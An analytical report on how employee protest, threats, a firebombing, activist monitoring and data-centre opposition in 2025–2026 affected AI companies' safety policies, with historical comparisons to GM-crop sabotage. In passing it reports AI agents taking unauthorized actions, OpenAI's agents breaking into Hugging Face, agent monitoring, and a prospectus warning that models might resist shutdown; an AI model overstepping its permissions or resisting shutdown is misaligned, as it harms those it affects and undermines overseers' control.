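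The letter may still have helped make slowing down a respectable position inside the companies, and Amodei borrowed its phrase for his September essay. Evidence that the letter changed the companies' conduct is hard to find. Anthropic paused some training over the summer, but Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) attributes that decision to incidents involving Anthropic's own models.

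### Why staff have leverage, and when it fails

Reis, drawing on work by the researcher Haydn Belfield, argues that AI workers have been able to influence their employers because they share a fairly coherent culture, which helps them organise, and because companies compete for a limited supply of them. An engineer who resigns may take months to replace and may join a rival. Candidates with several offers can also turn down an employer over a controversy.

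Employees also know things that outsiders don't. In a 2024 letter covered by The Hill, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued that, without effective government oversight, people like them were among the few who could hold the companies to account. They said broad confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking, and asked the companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks. Under such agreements, outsiders learn what employees know only if someone risks a job or a lawsuit, and six of the 13 signers stayed anonymous.

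The Nimbus dispute shows that scarce skills aren't enough to make an employee protest succeed. Google's engineers still had valuable skills, but far fewer of them took part than in the Maven dispute. The Maven protest gathered about 4,000 signatures in 2018, equal to nearly 5% of the workforce of Google's parent company. The 50 or so people dismissed over Nimbus in 2024 were about 0.03% of a workforce that had roughly doubled. Google could replace them easily, and the dismissals showed other employees that they might lose their jobs if they joined a sit-in.

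Google's employees also had more reason to fear for their jobs than in 2018, because the company had announced 12,000 job cuts in January 2023. Reis cites signs that large AI companies now do more military work with less resistance from staff. It is unclear whether staff resist less because they are more afraid or because more of them approve of the work, but either would help to explain why Google could drop its weapons exclusion in 2025.

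A larger protest might not have ended Nimbus. The contract was worth far more than Maven was at the time, and its reported terms might have kept Google from withdrawing even if the protest had gathered 4,000 signatures. The campaign faced these obstacles all at once, so we can't tell from its failure which was decisive. But neither successful protest required the company to break a contract. Google let Maven expire, and OpenAI changed the terms of its contract within days, with the customer's consent.

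## Threats and violence against OpenAI and Anthropic

Unlike the employees and customers who objected to military contracts, the people behind the threats and attacks of 2025 and 2026 mostly made no demand that a company could have met by rewriting a policy. The threats and attacks affected the companies and the protest movement, but there is little sign that they affected what developers promise about their models.

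### The incidents and the prosecutions

In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a reported threat from someone formerly associated with Stop AI. In the most serious incident, on 10 April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home. Nobody was hurt, and police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, the same day. Prosecutors allege that he also threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters and kill everyone inside, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

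He faces eight state charges, including two counts of attempted murder, and two federal charges involving explosives and an unregistered firearm, Courthouse News reported. On 5 May he pleaded not guilty to the state charges, which carry between 19 years and life in prison, according to The Next Web (2026). Federal prosecutors say he travelled to San Francisco intending to kill Altman. His public defender, Diamond Ward, told reporters in April that the case was "a property crime at best" (Bloomberg Government, *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, 2026).

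Ward has also said that he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time. At a hearing on 8 July, the court heard that he has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion (treatment instead of prosecution), but the defence was not pursuing it at that stage. The charges remain unproven, and the judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether the evidence justified a trial. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that police were also examining in June whether anyone had helped him.

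Two days after the firebombing, police arrested two people over a possible gunshot near Altman's home. The charge was negligent discharge of a firearm, and OpenAI told Fox News (2026) that the incident was unrelated to Altman and that there was no sign anyone had targeted his home. It therefore shouldn't count as violence against an AI developer, although some early coverage presented it as a second attack on him.

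Anthropic's staff received threats that same month. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, Wall Street Journal, July 2026) describes a man who entered the company's lobby on 15 April and told a guard that a top executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. The encounter ended without violence or an arrest. Another man, who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name, allegedly posted a threat to harm employees' children. San Francisco police have responded to several threats against staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, according to records the journalists saw.

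Ellis and colleagues describe a surge in violent rhetoric and threats. They are probably right, but the size of the surge is hard to judge. After the firebombing, guards had more reason to call the police about a strange visitor, and journalists had more reason to ask for the records, so some of the increase may be in reporting. The man in the lobby also said he had come to pass on a warning, so he may not have been threatening anyone himself.

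### Executive security and public language

Companies responded most quickly by buying protection. Rory Moran, who oversees executive security at a firm called United Security, told AFP there had been "a clear uptick" in demand from technology companies in recent months (The Straits Times' *Anxiety, resentment around AI spur violence against tech’s figureheads*). Moran's firm sells such protection, but Ellis and colleagues also found that executives at large and small companies were reconsidering their personal security.

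Luders's cost model helps explain why a company would choose security over concessions. An attack raises the disruption cost, but if the attacker has made no specific demand, the company has nothing to grant to end the threat. According to Ellis and colleagues, officers found a document that advocated killing the chief executives of AI companies and their investors, an aim that no revision of a safety framework could satisfy. Even when the demand is clear, giving in to violence would give other people a reason to try it. Guards reduce the danger whether or not there is a demand, and without rewarding violence.

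Within hours of the Molotov cocktail attack on his home, Altman published a blog post with a photo of his husband and their toddler, which he hoped would dissuade the next attacker (OPB, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged*, 2026). He admitted that he had underestimated the power of words and asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". But he called public fears about AI "justified" and wrote that much of the criticism of his industry came from "sincere concern" about very high stakes (The Indian Express, *Molotov cocktail thrown at Sam Altman's house*). Press accounts of the post mention no new safety commitment.

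Ellis and colleagues reported that executives were also rethinking how they talk to a wary public about their products. If that made them quieter about the dangers, the effect didn't last, as Amodei's September essay and Altman's reply to it show. In November Altman complained that people would accuse OpenAI of trying to capture its regulators if it talked too much about precautions, and would beg it not to kill them all if it talked only about speed (Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026)).

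These later warnings are poor evidence that the firebombing had no effect on how executives speak, because by then the executives also had the break-ins by OpenAI's agents to warn about. A fairer test would compare their speeches in the three months before 10 April with those in the three months after it, when the break-ins had not yet begun.

### Anthropic's monitoring of activists

In September 2026, The American Prospect reported that Anthropic was building "an extensive monitoring system" to track activists who oppose rapid AI development. The magazine relied on job advertisements and interviews with senior security officials at the company. It described the approach as "pre-crime", meaning that Anthropic tries to predict incidents and in some cases reports people to the police before any crime has occurred. Anthropic did not answer the magazine's request for comment before publication.

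Anthropic then rejected the headline and the framing. It said it was not building a predictive system to surveil activists and had never claimed to be, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic nella bufera*. It described the work as the ordinary physical security that any large company has to protect its staff.

The two accounts partly agree. Anthropic did not dispute the wording of a job advertisement for an "enterprise intelligence specialist", which listed activism among the threats to track, alongside terrorism, crime and geopolitical instability. It replied that activism was only one of many categories of risk that a security team watches. JawaPos' *Anthropic Pantau Aktivis Anti-AI, Bangun Sistem Pengawasan untuk Prediksi Protes* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already told the Wall Street Journal in July that it followed concerning behaviour by particular people over time to notice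 escalation early.

Prediction is a point of disagreement. Clubic's *Anthropic surveille-t-elle les militants anti-IA avec un système de «précrime» ?* quotes, in French, an Anthropic security official who described the goal as gathering "proactive, predictive and preventive" intelligence about threats. The company can reasonably say that predicting threats is different from predicting protests, but that distinction is harder to maintain when the same team watches for both and the job advertisement lists activism alongside terrorism.

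In the police referral that Clubic describes in most detail, which did not involve a protest, a man told Claude on 14 August that he had just bought a rifle and had Amodei in his sights. Anthropic informed the San Francisco police five days later, but its employee declined to show investigators the full messages, citing company policy. The police made no arrest, and the man later said he had been joking. Few people would object to a company reporting such a message, but five days seems a long delay if Anthropic thought the threat was real. The refusal to hand over the messages also supports a complaint, reported by TecnoAndroid, that Anthropic has named people to the police without supplying concrete evidence against them.

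The stronger objection concerns peaceful protesters. One of the security managers said in a podcast that an outside firm had warned Anthropic about a protest near a travelling executive, which let the executive avoid it. According to Common Dreams, the technology journalist Brian Merchant mocked the company for needing a surveillance system "to avoid contact with the public". Organisers usually want people to know the time and place of a public demonstration, so looking them up is not sinister in itself. But campaigners may be less willing to join a march if they believe the company will keep a file on them. None of these accounts establishes that Anthropic has reported anyone to the police merely for protesting.

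It is also unclear how much of the system is a response to the April violence. Clubic dates the protest warning to the previous year, so Anthropic was already watching for demonstrations before the firebombing. The attack and the threats that followed made this monitoring easier to justify and may have led the company to expand it.

### Safety frameworks before and after the firebombing

One can check for an effect on safety policy by comparing the companies' frameworks in the three months before 10 April 2026 with those in the three months after. The second period ends on 10 July, the day before OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face, so it excludes that incident, the most important alternative explanation for that summer's changes.

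| Date (2026) | Change | Relation to the firebombing |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* removes the promise to pause | 45 days before |
| April | Anthropic's versions 3.1 and 3.2 | Unclear, since METR's archive gives only the month |
| May to July | Anthropic's version 3.3 | After |
| 8 July | Anthropic's version 3.4 takes effect | 89 days after |
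| August | OpenAI redrafts its Preparedness Framework | Outside the three months |

Anthropic made the biggest change, dropping its promise to pause, more than six weeks before the firebombing, so the attack can't have caused it. Anthropic says it updated the policy in February to reflect its current understanding of AI and of how to reduce catastrophic risk.

The later versions are weak evidence of an effect, even though they came out in the period when one would be expected, because Anthropic revises its policy often. With or without an attack on an executive, the chance of at least one new version in any three months is about 50% at its long-run rate of revision and 71% at its recent rate.

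OpenAI is the better test of whether attacks change safety policy because it was the company under attack. The rewrite of its framework that journalists reported came four months later, after the agents' break-in. If fear of further attacks had driven its safety policy, OpenAI would have had reason to act in April or May. By contrast, Altman said in November that the break-in had led the company to move a quarter of its product engineers to safety work.

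The attack could still have affected policy in ways that weren't made public. Executives might have become more willing to spend money on safety, or less willing to name the staff responsible for dangerous-capability tests, and neither change would necessarily appear in a safety framework. But there is no public evidence of either, and the more visible responses are easier to explain as attempts to protect people than as concessions.

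### What PauseAI and Stop AI did

After the attack, the protest groups had to explain their connection to the suspect. PauseAI said that he had no role in the group but had joined its forum on Discord, a chat platform, about two years earlier. He had posted 34 messages there. None explicitly called for violence, though PauseAI said that someone had flagged one as "ambiguous", Fortune (2026) reported. Discord banned him after the attack. The Future of Life Institute also condemned the attack, and its president, Anthony Aguirre, said that violence and intimidation "have no place in the conversation about the future of AI".

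Stop AI's members openly break the law, so the group had more to explain about which actions it rules out. Its co-founder Valerie Sizemore said that the suspect had asked on its Discord server whether he could discuss violence against the founders of AI companies. Moderators told him he would be banned if he did, and he never returned. Sizemore urged people worried about AI to take non-violent action.

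The rule served its purpose of keeping the group's server from becoming a place to discuss attacks, but it could do little more. PauseAI's forum and Stop AI's server both put the groups in contact with people they hadn't chosen and barely knew, and banning someone from a server doesn't change his mind. If Sizemore's account is complete, the exchange was also a possible warning sign, though nobody could have known from one question what would happen later.

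Sizemore, who had condemned the violence, added that she hoped the attack would be "the icebreaking moment" that made everyone listen to the public. Social scientists call the influence of radicals on peaceful groups with similar aims a radical flank effect, and it can help or harm those groups. Politicians might prefer to talk to PauseAI because it looks reasonable compared with someone who throws a firebomb, or they might avoid anyone associated with the suspect's opinions. AFP reported that PauseAI and Stop AI were worried about the second possibility.

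The available figures don't show which effect was larger. The San Francisco march in July seems to have been at least as large as the one in March, so the firebombing evidently didn't stop people from marching. But the July crowd might have been larger without it, and the two marches differed in their demands and publicity. Membership lists, donations or repeated polls with the same question would be better measures if they covered the months before and after the attack.

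AFP found that many commenters on TikTok and similar platforms had played down or justified the attacks, comparing those involved to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of murdering the head of an American health insurer in 2024. These commenters are not a representative sample of the public. Their reaction also doesn't show support for stricter rules on AI, since someone can resent rich executives without having any view about model testing.

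### The dispute over talk of extinction

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reported that within days, some Silicon Valley figures were accusing AI's critics of inspiring political violence. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, told AFP that talk of AI's "existential risk", rather than worries about jobs or the environment, had radicalised the suspect. She wanted a broader discussion of how talk of extinction "radicalizes the most vulnerable individuals".

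Dean Ball, a former AI policy adviser to the Trump administration, blamed the campaigners more directly. He wrote that the language of "the pause/stop crowd" was out of control and had got worse over time. He thought it had always had the potential to cause violence, and that the danger was no longer hypothetical.

The reply is that warning people about a danger is not the same as telling them to attack someone. American law makes roughly the same distinction. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government can punish speech as incitement only if the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and the speech is likely to produce it. A prediction that AI could kill everyone falls well short of that standard, particularly when the speaker recommends lawful action, such as writing to a member of parliament.

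The companies' leaders have given the same warning. In 2023 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. If such statements make violence more likely, the companies have contributed too, and they have far larger audiences than PauseAI. Voters and legislators also need to hear the warnings if they are true.

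These replies don't fully answer Weiss-Blatt. Her claim was about how words affect vulnerable people, and it can be true even of speech that is lawful, sincere and correct. A statement can also lead to violence while being harmless to nearly everyone who hears it. To use invented numbers, if 50 million people heard that AI may end humanity and one in 10 million of them responded by attacking someone, there would be five attacks.

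Her claim is hard to test with one case. Prosecutors said the suspect had written about his opposition to AI companies, which supports her account of how he chose his target. His lawyer said he was acutely psychotic. Both could be true, because illness might explain why he became violent while what he had read explained whom he blamed. But if he would otherwise have attacked somebody else, the warnings changed his target without adding to the violence. The attack around the same time on an Indianapolis councillor's home, apparently over a data centre, suggests that grievances about AI other than fear of extinction can also lead to violence.

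Mauro Lubrano, who lectures in international relations at the University of Bath, partly sided with the critics. He told AFP that it was "not that accurate" to call the attackers lone wolves, because they belong to an online ecosystem. He compared the attacks with the vandalism of Tesla cars and dealerships in 2025. That comparison doesn't support the case against talk of extinction in particular, since the anger at Tesla was about Elon Musk's work for the Trump administration.

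To go from believing that AI is dangerous to attacking the people who build it, someone has to conclude that violence is justified and that it would reduce the danger. Kaufmyn's necessity defence resembles the first conclusion, but she applied it to sitting in front of a door. The second is very doubtful, because OpenAI and its competitors would have continued without Altman, and OpenAI would probably have had more public sympathy. Campaigners who believe their own warnings therefore have a practical as well as a moral reason to say that they oppose violence whenever they describe the danger.

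It also matters whom the warnings blame. Executives who say that AI might cause extinction usually present their own companies as part of the solution, while some protesters accuse those executives by name of putting everyone's life at risk, as Reichstadter did with Amodei. That is a legitimate criticism of a powerful man, but it gives an unstable reader a target that an abstract warning does not. Campaigners could take Ball's complaint seriously on this point without softening their warnings about AI itself.

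## Opposition to data centres and attacks on them

The campaign against data centres is far larger than the protests outside developers' offices, and it has won more. Residents have stopped projects worth billions of dollars, and voters in dozens of places have approved restrictions. Opponents most often complain about higher electricity bills, water use, noise, falling property values and the loss of green space, according to Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*. Most aren't asking developers to make their models safer.

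### Counting the opposition

The most widely quoted figures come from Data Center Watch, a project of 10a Labs, a consulting firm that helps clients judge the political risks to large data centre projects. Gizmodo's *75 Data Center Projects Were Disrupted in the First Quarter of 2026* describes 10a Labs as an AI research and red-teaming firm, which tests systems by attacking them. 10a Labs sells the detailed versions of Data Center Watch's reports, so it has a commercial reason to present the opposition as important.

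Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* reports 396 active opposition groups at the end of 2025 and 833 three months later. In those three months, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion, roughly as much as in all of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) gives Data Center Watch's count for April to June as 45 projects and 843 groups. Because the number of groups barely grew that quarter after more than doubling in the previous one, some of the earlier jump may have come from finding groups that already existed.

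Another firm, Relae, counted 16 cancelled projects in the third quarter (Johnson 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*). McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, puts the planned investment halted that quarter at about $64 billion. Relae's count covers cancellations but not delays, so it can't be compared with the previous quarter's 45.

Data Center Watch calls a project blocked if the authorities refuse it or the developer withdraws it in response to local opposition. It calls a project delayed if it is behind schedule but the developer is still seeking approval. If a developer withdraws one project and proposes a similar one nearby, Data Center Watch counts the second as a separate project and keeps the first in the blocked total.

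That rule affects the largest blocked project in the firm's first report, which covered the period to March 2025. The developer Tract withdrew a $14 billion project in Arizona in May 2024, after residents pressed officials not to rezone the land. Three months later it announced a similar project in the same area, this time with the mayor's support. The withdrawn project made up nearly four-fifths of the $18 billion that Data Center Watch listed as blocked, so most of that money may simply have moved. The list of delayed projects has a similar problem, because it includes a $3 billion project in Powhatan County, Virginia, that officials had approved five months before the list's closing date.

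The dollar figures may also include projects that developers would never have built. Analysts at the investment firm Bernstein thought only about 35% of the planned American pipeline was credible, according to Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays*. If the same share applied to the $130 billion, the loss would be about $46 billion. The share is probably higher among contested projects, since a project has to be fairly concrete before its neighbours fight it, but the $130 billion is still closer to an upper limit than an estimate.

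Data Center Watch itself warns that opposition is not the only cause of construction delays. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported that up to half of the projects due to open worldwide in 2026 might be late, and listed power limits and shortages of grid equipment as causes alongside opposition. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells its own forecasts, dismissed such claims because they take speculative announcements at face value. Hindustan Times also cites higher borrowing costs as a cause of delays.

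Votes and surveys are better evidence that the opposition is broad. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's latest survey, 61% of American adults opposed data centres in their area, up from 49% in the spring, according to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. In the elections of 3 November 2026, voters favoured restrictions in 40 of 41 local ballot contests, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The measures included five full bans and 12 partial ones. Governments have also begun to act before anyone proposes a project. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) reports that Independence County, Arkansas, adopted a moratorium through 2031 because of concerns about its water supply, although there was no specific proposal.

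### Whether construction has slowed

So far the opposition has had little visible effect on total construction. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026) used satellite images to date when work began at American sites. Developers began building 8.4 gigawatts (GW) of capacity between July and September, 28% less than the record 11.7 GW of the previous quarter. But that was the third-highest quarter on record, and October was the second-highest month. Cleanview counted 58 GW under construction, nearly as much as the 65 GW already operating.

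*Data Center Report* (Guckes and Bell, 2026) puts data centre construction spending at $81.5 billion for the first half of 2026, more than the $72.5 billion for all of 2025.

These totals show that a record boom can continue even when many projects are blocked. Developers might have built even more without the opposition, so the totals don't prove that it failed. The restrictions may reduce construction later, since most of them affect projects that haven't started. Cleanview found that nine states, which hold 41% of planned capacity, have a governor or governor-elect who has promised or imposed a pause.

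### Amazon's plan for Loudoun County

Amazon gave up a data centre project in Loudoun County, Virginia, within three months of filing its plans, according to Freedom Bunker's *Data Center Alley Goes Dark* (2026), which relays reporting by the Washington Post and others. The county is an unlikely place for residents to stop a data centre, because its roughly 233 data centre buildings produced about $1.2 billion in property tax in the 2026 fiscal year, or 39% of the county's budget.

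Early in 2026 Amazon paid $427 million for a 122-acre former university campus. Juli Briskman, a member of the county board, said the price was about four times the assessed value because the zoning made data centres "a reasonable expectation". In late July Amazon filed a plan for four buildings with more than 800,000 square feet. Briskman promised to fight it, and many residents objected. By September the board's chair, Phyllis Randall, was meeting Amazon because the two sides seemed likely to disagree about what the law allowed on the site.

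In October Randall announced a settlement under which Amazon will never build data centres on the land and will turn most of it over to housing and mixed use. Amazon will give the county 25 acres for an arts centre and recreation, plus $5 million for housing. The land and cash together are worth about $70 million. Amazon avoided a lawsuit, which it said would have been costly.

The residents' opposition probably mattered, since it gave elected officials a reason to contest a land use that brings in so much tax. The unclear zoning mattered too, because Amazon might have held out if it had been sure of winning in court. Luders's model suggests the company had another reason to settle. Amazon says it has invested more than $63 billion in the county since 2011, so the goodwill of local officials was worth far more to it than one site, and it could still use the land for housing.

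In Peculiar, Missouri, a group called Don't Dump Data in Peculiar campaigned against a $1.5 billion data centre project from June 2024. The board of aldermen sent the proposal back to the planning committee in August, and in October the city moved to remove data centres from its zoning code. Campaigns like this one can succeed without persuading the company, because a local government can refuse permission. City governments have no comparable power over an AI developer's safety framework.

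### The shooting in Indianapolis and the vandalism in Montreal

Very few opponents have used violence. On 6 April 2026, four days before the firebombing of Altman's home, someone shot at the house of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre project, and left a note reading "no data centres". The AFP report in The Straits Times mentions no change to the project or to Gibson's position. Other councillors might have become more reluctant to support data centres in public. There is no public evidence of this, but they would have good reason not to admit it.

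Residents could already use lawful means to remove officials for backing a data centre. In June 2023, voters in Cascade Locks, Oregon, recalled two port officials who had supported a $100 million data centre, and the new board cancelled the project the following month.

In September 2026 vandals attacked the Montreal building of Mila, Quebec's AI research institute, and a nearby building belonging to an AI company. *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a police spokesperson who believed that about ten people took part. Despite the headline, the spokesperson described only broken windows and graffiti. One slogan was a call to burn data centres. Police questioned a woman found near the scene and released her without conditions.

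Wilkins reports no policy change by either organisation. Even if the vandals had frightened everyone inside, they would have had trouble changing policy on data centres, because a research institute doesn't decide whether Google or OpenAI builds another one.

### What the companies offered

Technology companies have conceded most readily on electricity bills. Anthropic promised to pay for all the upgrades needed to connect its data centres to the grid, including the share that other customers would normally cover. The Verge noted that the company gave no details of any agreements with energy suppliers, and that Microsoft and Meta were making commitments too. Anthropic also promised to secure new power generation and invest in systems that ease the load on the grid at peak times, according to Financial Express.

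Smartmania's *Anthropic varuje před vlastním vstupem na burzu* describes the promise as covering only price rises caused by Anthropic's own data centres, while the company has so far rented its computing power from the largest cloud providers. The promise will matter more as Anthropic builds up its own network. Companies may also be offering what regulators would soon demand. According to Tom's Hardware, Virginia now requires large data centre operators to pay for transmission lines built only for them, and many other places are introducing similar rules.

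Meta agreed to buy 7 GW of power for a site in Louisiana. Entergy, the utility selling the power, claims that Meta's payments will save its other customers $20 billion over 20 years. The deal could benefit those customers, and it also allows Meta to build one of the largest data centres in the country.

The companies have mostly argued that critics exaggerate how much water data centres use. Altman says 38,000 ChatGPT queries use as much water as growing one almond. Microsoft says its new data centre design uses as little water as a restaurant. If Microsoft is right, the design does address the complaint, but neither statement is a promise to a particular town.

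Payments to communities may become more common. The day after the Loudoun settlement, President Trump urged developers to win support by paying a "dividend" to communities or individuals. Trump wanted such payments to help get data centres built, but Amazon's $70 million settled its dispute with the county without securing the data centre.

None of these concessions has a reported term about model safety, so a developer can keep them all without testing a model more thoroughly, delaying a release or letting in an outside examiner. This reflects what the campaigners asked for. According to Data Center Watch, 17 ballot measures that had advanced by September dealt with zoning, voter approval, energy and water use, noise, and guarantees attached to tax breaks. A measure in Grove City, Ohio, for example, would apply to any development above 50 acres, 20 megawatts (MW) or 500,000 gallons of water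 a day, regardless of how careful the developer is about AI safety.

### Anthropic's warning to investors

When Anthropic published the prospectus for its share sale in October 2026, it named opposition to data centres as a risk to the business. TNOnline's *Anthropic cita movimento contra centros de dados nos EUA como um problema*, drawing on Dow Jones, reports that the company thought this opposition had become more organised and better coordinated between jurisdictions, and that it expected its prominence to draw attention to projects associated with it.

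Anthropic's prospectus lists specific ways in which opposition to data centres could hurt the company. New York has paused state permits for large new data centres, and Texas can cut off big electricity users in an emergency, as Smartmania explains. Both states are central to a $50 billion building plan that Anthropic announced in 2025. Raimonde's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of power, water and climate-related risks* reports that the company also acknowledged that the backlash could damage its reputation. As an example from a competitor's supply chain, she cites Oracle, which in September invoked force majeure (a clause that excuses a party from obligations because of events outside its control) over a New Mexico campus intended for OpenAI. Environmental groups and regulatory setbacks had complicated the search for power.

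A prospectus is imperfect evidence of what a company fears, because firms list risks partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits. Listing a risk takes little effort and doesn't show how likely the company thinks it is. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the risks took up nearly a third of the document.

This risk appears serious because Anthropic had committed $895.4 billion to computing and infrastructure, with about $70 billion due within a year. newmoney's *Anthropic*, citing the Financial Times, reports that some payments may fall due before the sites are running. A county that delays a data centre by a year could therefore cost Anthropic much more than any protest outside its offices.

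In Luders's terms, opponents of data centres can impose the high disruption cost that the marchers could not. But Anthropic responded to that cost by paying for grid upgrades and looking for sites abroad. It told investors that it was expanding its international network to reduce these risks and depend less on the United States. *Le géant de l'IA Anthropic reconnaît une perte nette colossale* (2026) reports that most of its capacity was still American and that it had signed letters of intent for new facilities abroad, which companies often do before they have a binding contract. According to newmoney, Anthropic was also developing about a dozen large data centres in North America, so for now the foreign sites look more like a backup than a replacement for American ones.

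The prospectus also warns at length about the models. According to CBS News, Anthropic wrote that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that models might resist being shut down. Press accounts of the prospectus don't connect those warnings with the opposition to data centres, or describe any safety measure as a response to that opposition.

### Delay as a safety measure

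Neighbours who oppose a data centre might make AI safer even if they care only about noise. Developers need many chips to train frontier models, and those chips need buildings and electricity. The argument is that delaying the buildings would also delay more capable models, giving researchers and governments longer to prepare. Anthropic says that demand for computing power has historically exceeded supply, so a shortage of sites should constrain the company.

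A simple calculation gives an idea of how much time is at stake. If capacity normally doubles every T months, and opposition leaves it a share s below that path, companies reach any given level later by

delay = T × log₂(1 / (1 − s))

The 58 GW under construction would nearly double American capacity, and Axios reports typical build times of 12 to 18 months, so 18 months is a reasonable value for the doubling time, T. If opposition left capacity 20% below its normal path, the delay would be about 5.8 months. If developers built half of the missing capacity elsewhere, the shortfall would be 10% and the delay about 2.7 months.

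Those delays are meaningful by the industry's standards, since Amodei considered Anthropic's six-week postponement substantial. But the delay to the models would be shorter, because developers also improve them through better training methods, and a company short of chips can divert some from serving customers to finish a training run.

Lior Prosor, an investor quoted in *Le géant de l'IA Anthropic reconnaît une perte nette colossale*, said that data centres now starting the permit process wouldn't open before the second half of 2028. Blocking them would not affect the models that companies will train before then. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* recorded in October that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had grown from 421 to 618 MW and Anthropic's Lake Mariner site from 42 to 210 MW.

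Critics of the idea reply that the work will simply move. Some evidence from within the United States supports this. In addition to the Tract case, a company called DC Blox withdrew a $500 million project near Richmond, Virginia, in November 2024 and three months later proposed a smaller one for the same site, on land that needed no rezoning. Baron Fung of Dell'Oro Group, a market research firm, told Reuters that developers could shift demand to another site, though this would take some time and money.

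The international evidence is more ambiguous. According to Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026), North America's share of the power planned for giant new data centres fell from 80% in 2025 to 64% in the first half of 2026, while the share for Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose from 14% to 21%. Opposition may have pushed some projects abroad, but other regions might have announced more large projects anyway. ABI Research forecasts that large training clusters will be built at remote sites with their own power, on federal land, and in countries such as Canada and the Gulf states. The forecast appears in *2026 U.S. Midterm Elections to Slow New Data Center Construction* (2026), a press release for a report that the consultancy sells. Training is well suited to such places because, unlike running a chatbot, it doesn't have to happen near users.

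Relocation weakens the case for delay but doesn't defeat it, because moving takes time. The worry about less careful developers is harder to answer, because opponents who work through permits slow down the companies that wait for them. Tom's Hardware reports that Colossus 2, a data centre belonging to Musk's xAI, ran on 59 gas turbines without permits. If that is right, a developer willing to do the same could gain on rivals that follow the rules. xAI already had one of the weaker records on safety reporting.

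A developer that is short of computing power may also end up paying a competitor for it. Anthropic rents computing power from Musk's SpaceX, and newmoney reports that this spending has raised SpaceX's revenue significantly. *Anthropic’s SpaceX compute deal comes as AI data center backlash grows* (Goldman, 2026) discusses the deal alongside the growing backlash, but doesn't establish that the backlash caused the deal. Anthropic had other reasons to be short of capacity, including rapid growth in demand for Claude.

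A shortage of chips could even make some safety work harder to sustain. OpenAI's new monitoring of its agents added about 20% to the computing they needed, according to Constantin. When chips are scarce, this monitoring takes computing away from paying customers or the next training run, and a company under pressure might cut the monitoring first. A developer that chose to slow down could use the spare time and chips for safety tests, but one that slows down because a county refused a permit hasn't made that choice.

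Residents and supporters of delay also want different outcomes from the same negotiations. If a company pays for the grid, uses little water and keeps the noise down, many residents will have what they asked for and the data centre can go ahead, which is what people who want to slow AI development are trying to prevent.

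## Sabotage and intimidation in crop science, animal testing and abortion care

The attacks on AI developers and data centres are too few and too recent to measure their long-term effects. Three other industries had years of property damage or violence, and researchers have had time to study what followed. From the 1990s, activists destroyed trials of genetically modified (GM) crops in several European countries. From 1999, a campaign tried to close Huntingdon Life Sciences, a British company that tested products on animals, by driving away the businesses it depended on. In the United States, opponents of abortion attacked clinics for decades and murdered several people who worked there.

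### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Europe largely turned away from GM crops at the end of the 1990s. In 2002 farmers grew them on about 58.7 million hectares worldwide, but the EU had little more than 25,000 hectares of GM maize in Spain. Several factors contributed to this shift within a few years.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 1996 | The British government announces a probable link between mad cow disease and a fatal human illness |
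| November 1996 | A French newspaper warns its readers about "mad soya" from the United States |
| February 1997 | Scientists announce that they have cloned a sheep, Dolly |
| 1997 | Some European governments ban GM crops that the EU had approved |
| March 1998 | Iceland, a British supermarket chain, drops GM ingredients |
| October 1998 | The EU stops authorising new GM crops |
| Spring 1999 | Other large supermarkets and food manufacturers drop GM ingredients |
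| June 1999 | Five governments say they will block new approvals |
| May 2004 | The EU approves a GM maize for import, which ends the moratorium |

The moratorium was "de facto" because the EU never adopted it as law. Enough governments refused to approve anything new until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and on tracing ingredients.

Activists destroyed crop trials throughout this period. Marcel Kuntz, a French plant scientist, listed more than 70 acts of vandalism against public research in Germany, the UK, France and Switzerland, according to ISAAA's *GM Research Vandalized in Europe* (2010). ISAAA promotes agricultural biotechnology, but the list may well understate the total because it covers only academic and government research. Times Higher Education's *Destruction of experimental GMO field trials is unacceptable, says Busquin* (2002) reports that the EU's research commissioner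 protested after activists wrecked an authorised rapeseed trial in Belgium, the latest in a series of attacks across Europe.

Requests to start GM field trials in Europe fell from a peak of 254 in 1998 to 61 in 2001 and an estimated 33 in 2002, while the United States had 900 to 1,100 a year. The figures come from *Europe sees sharp decline in GMO research*, the campaign group GMWatch's copy of an article in *Nature Biotechnology*.

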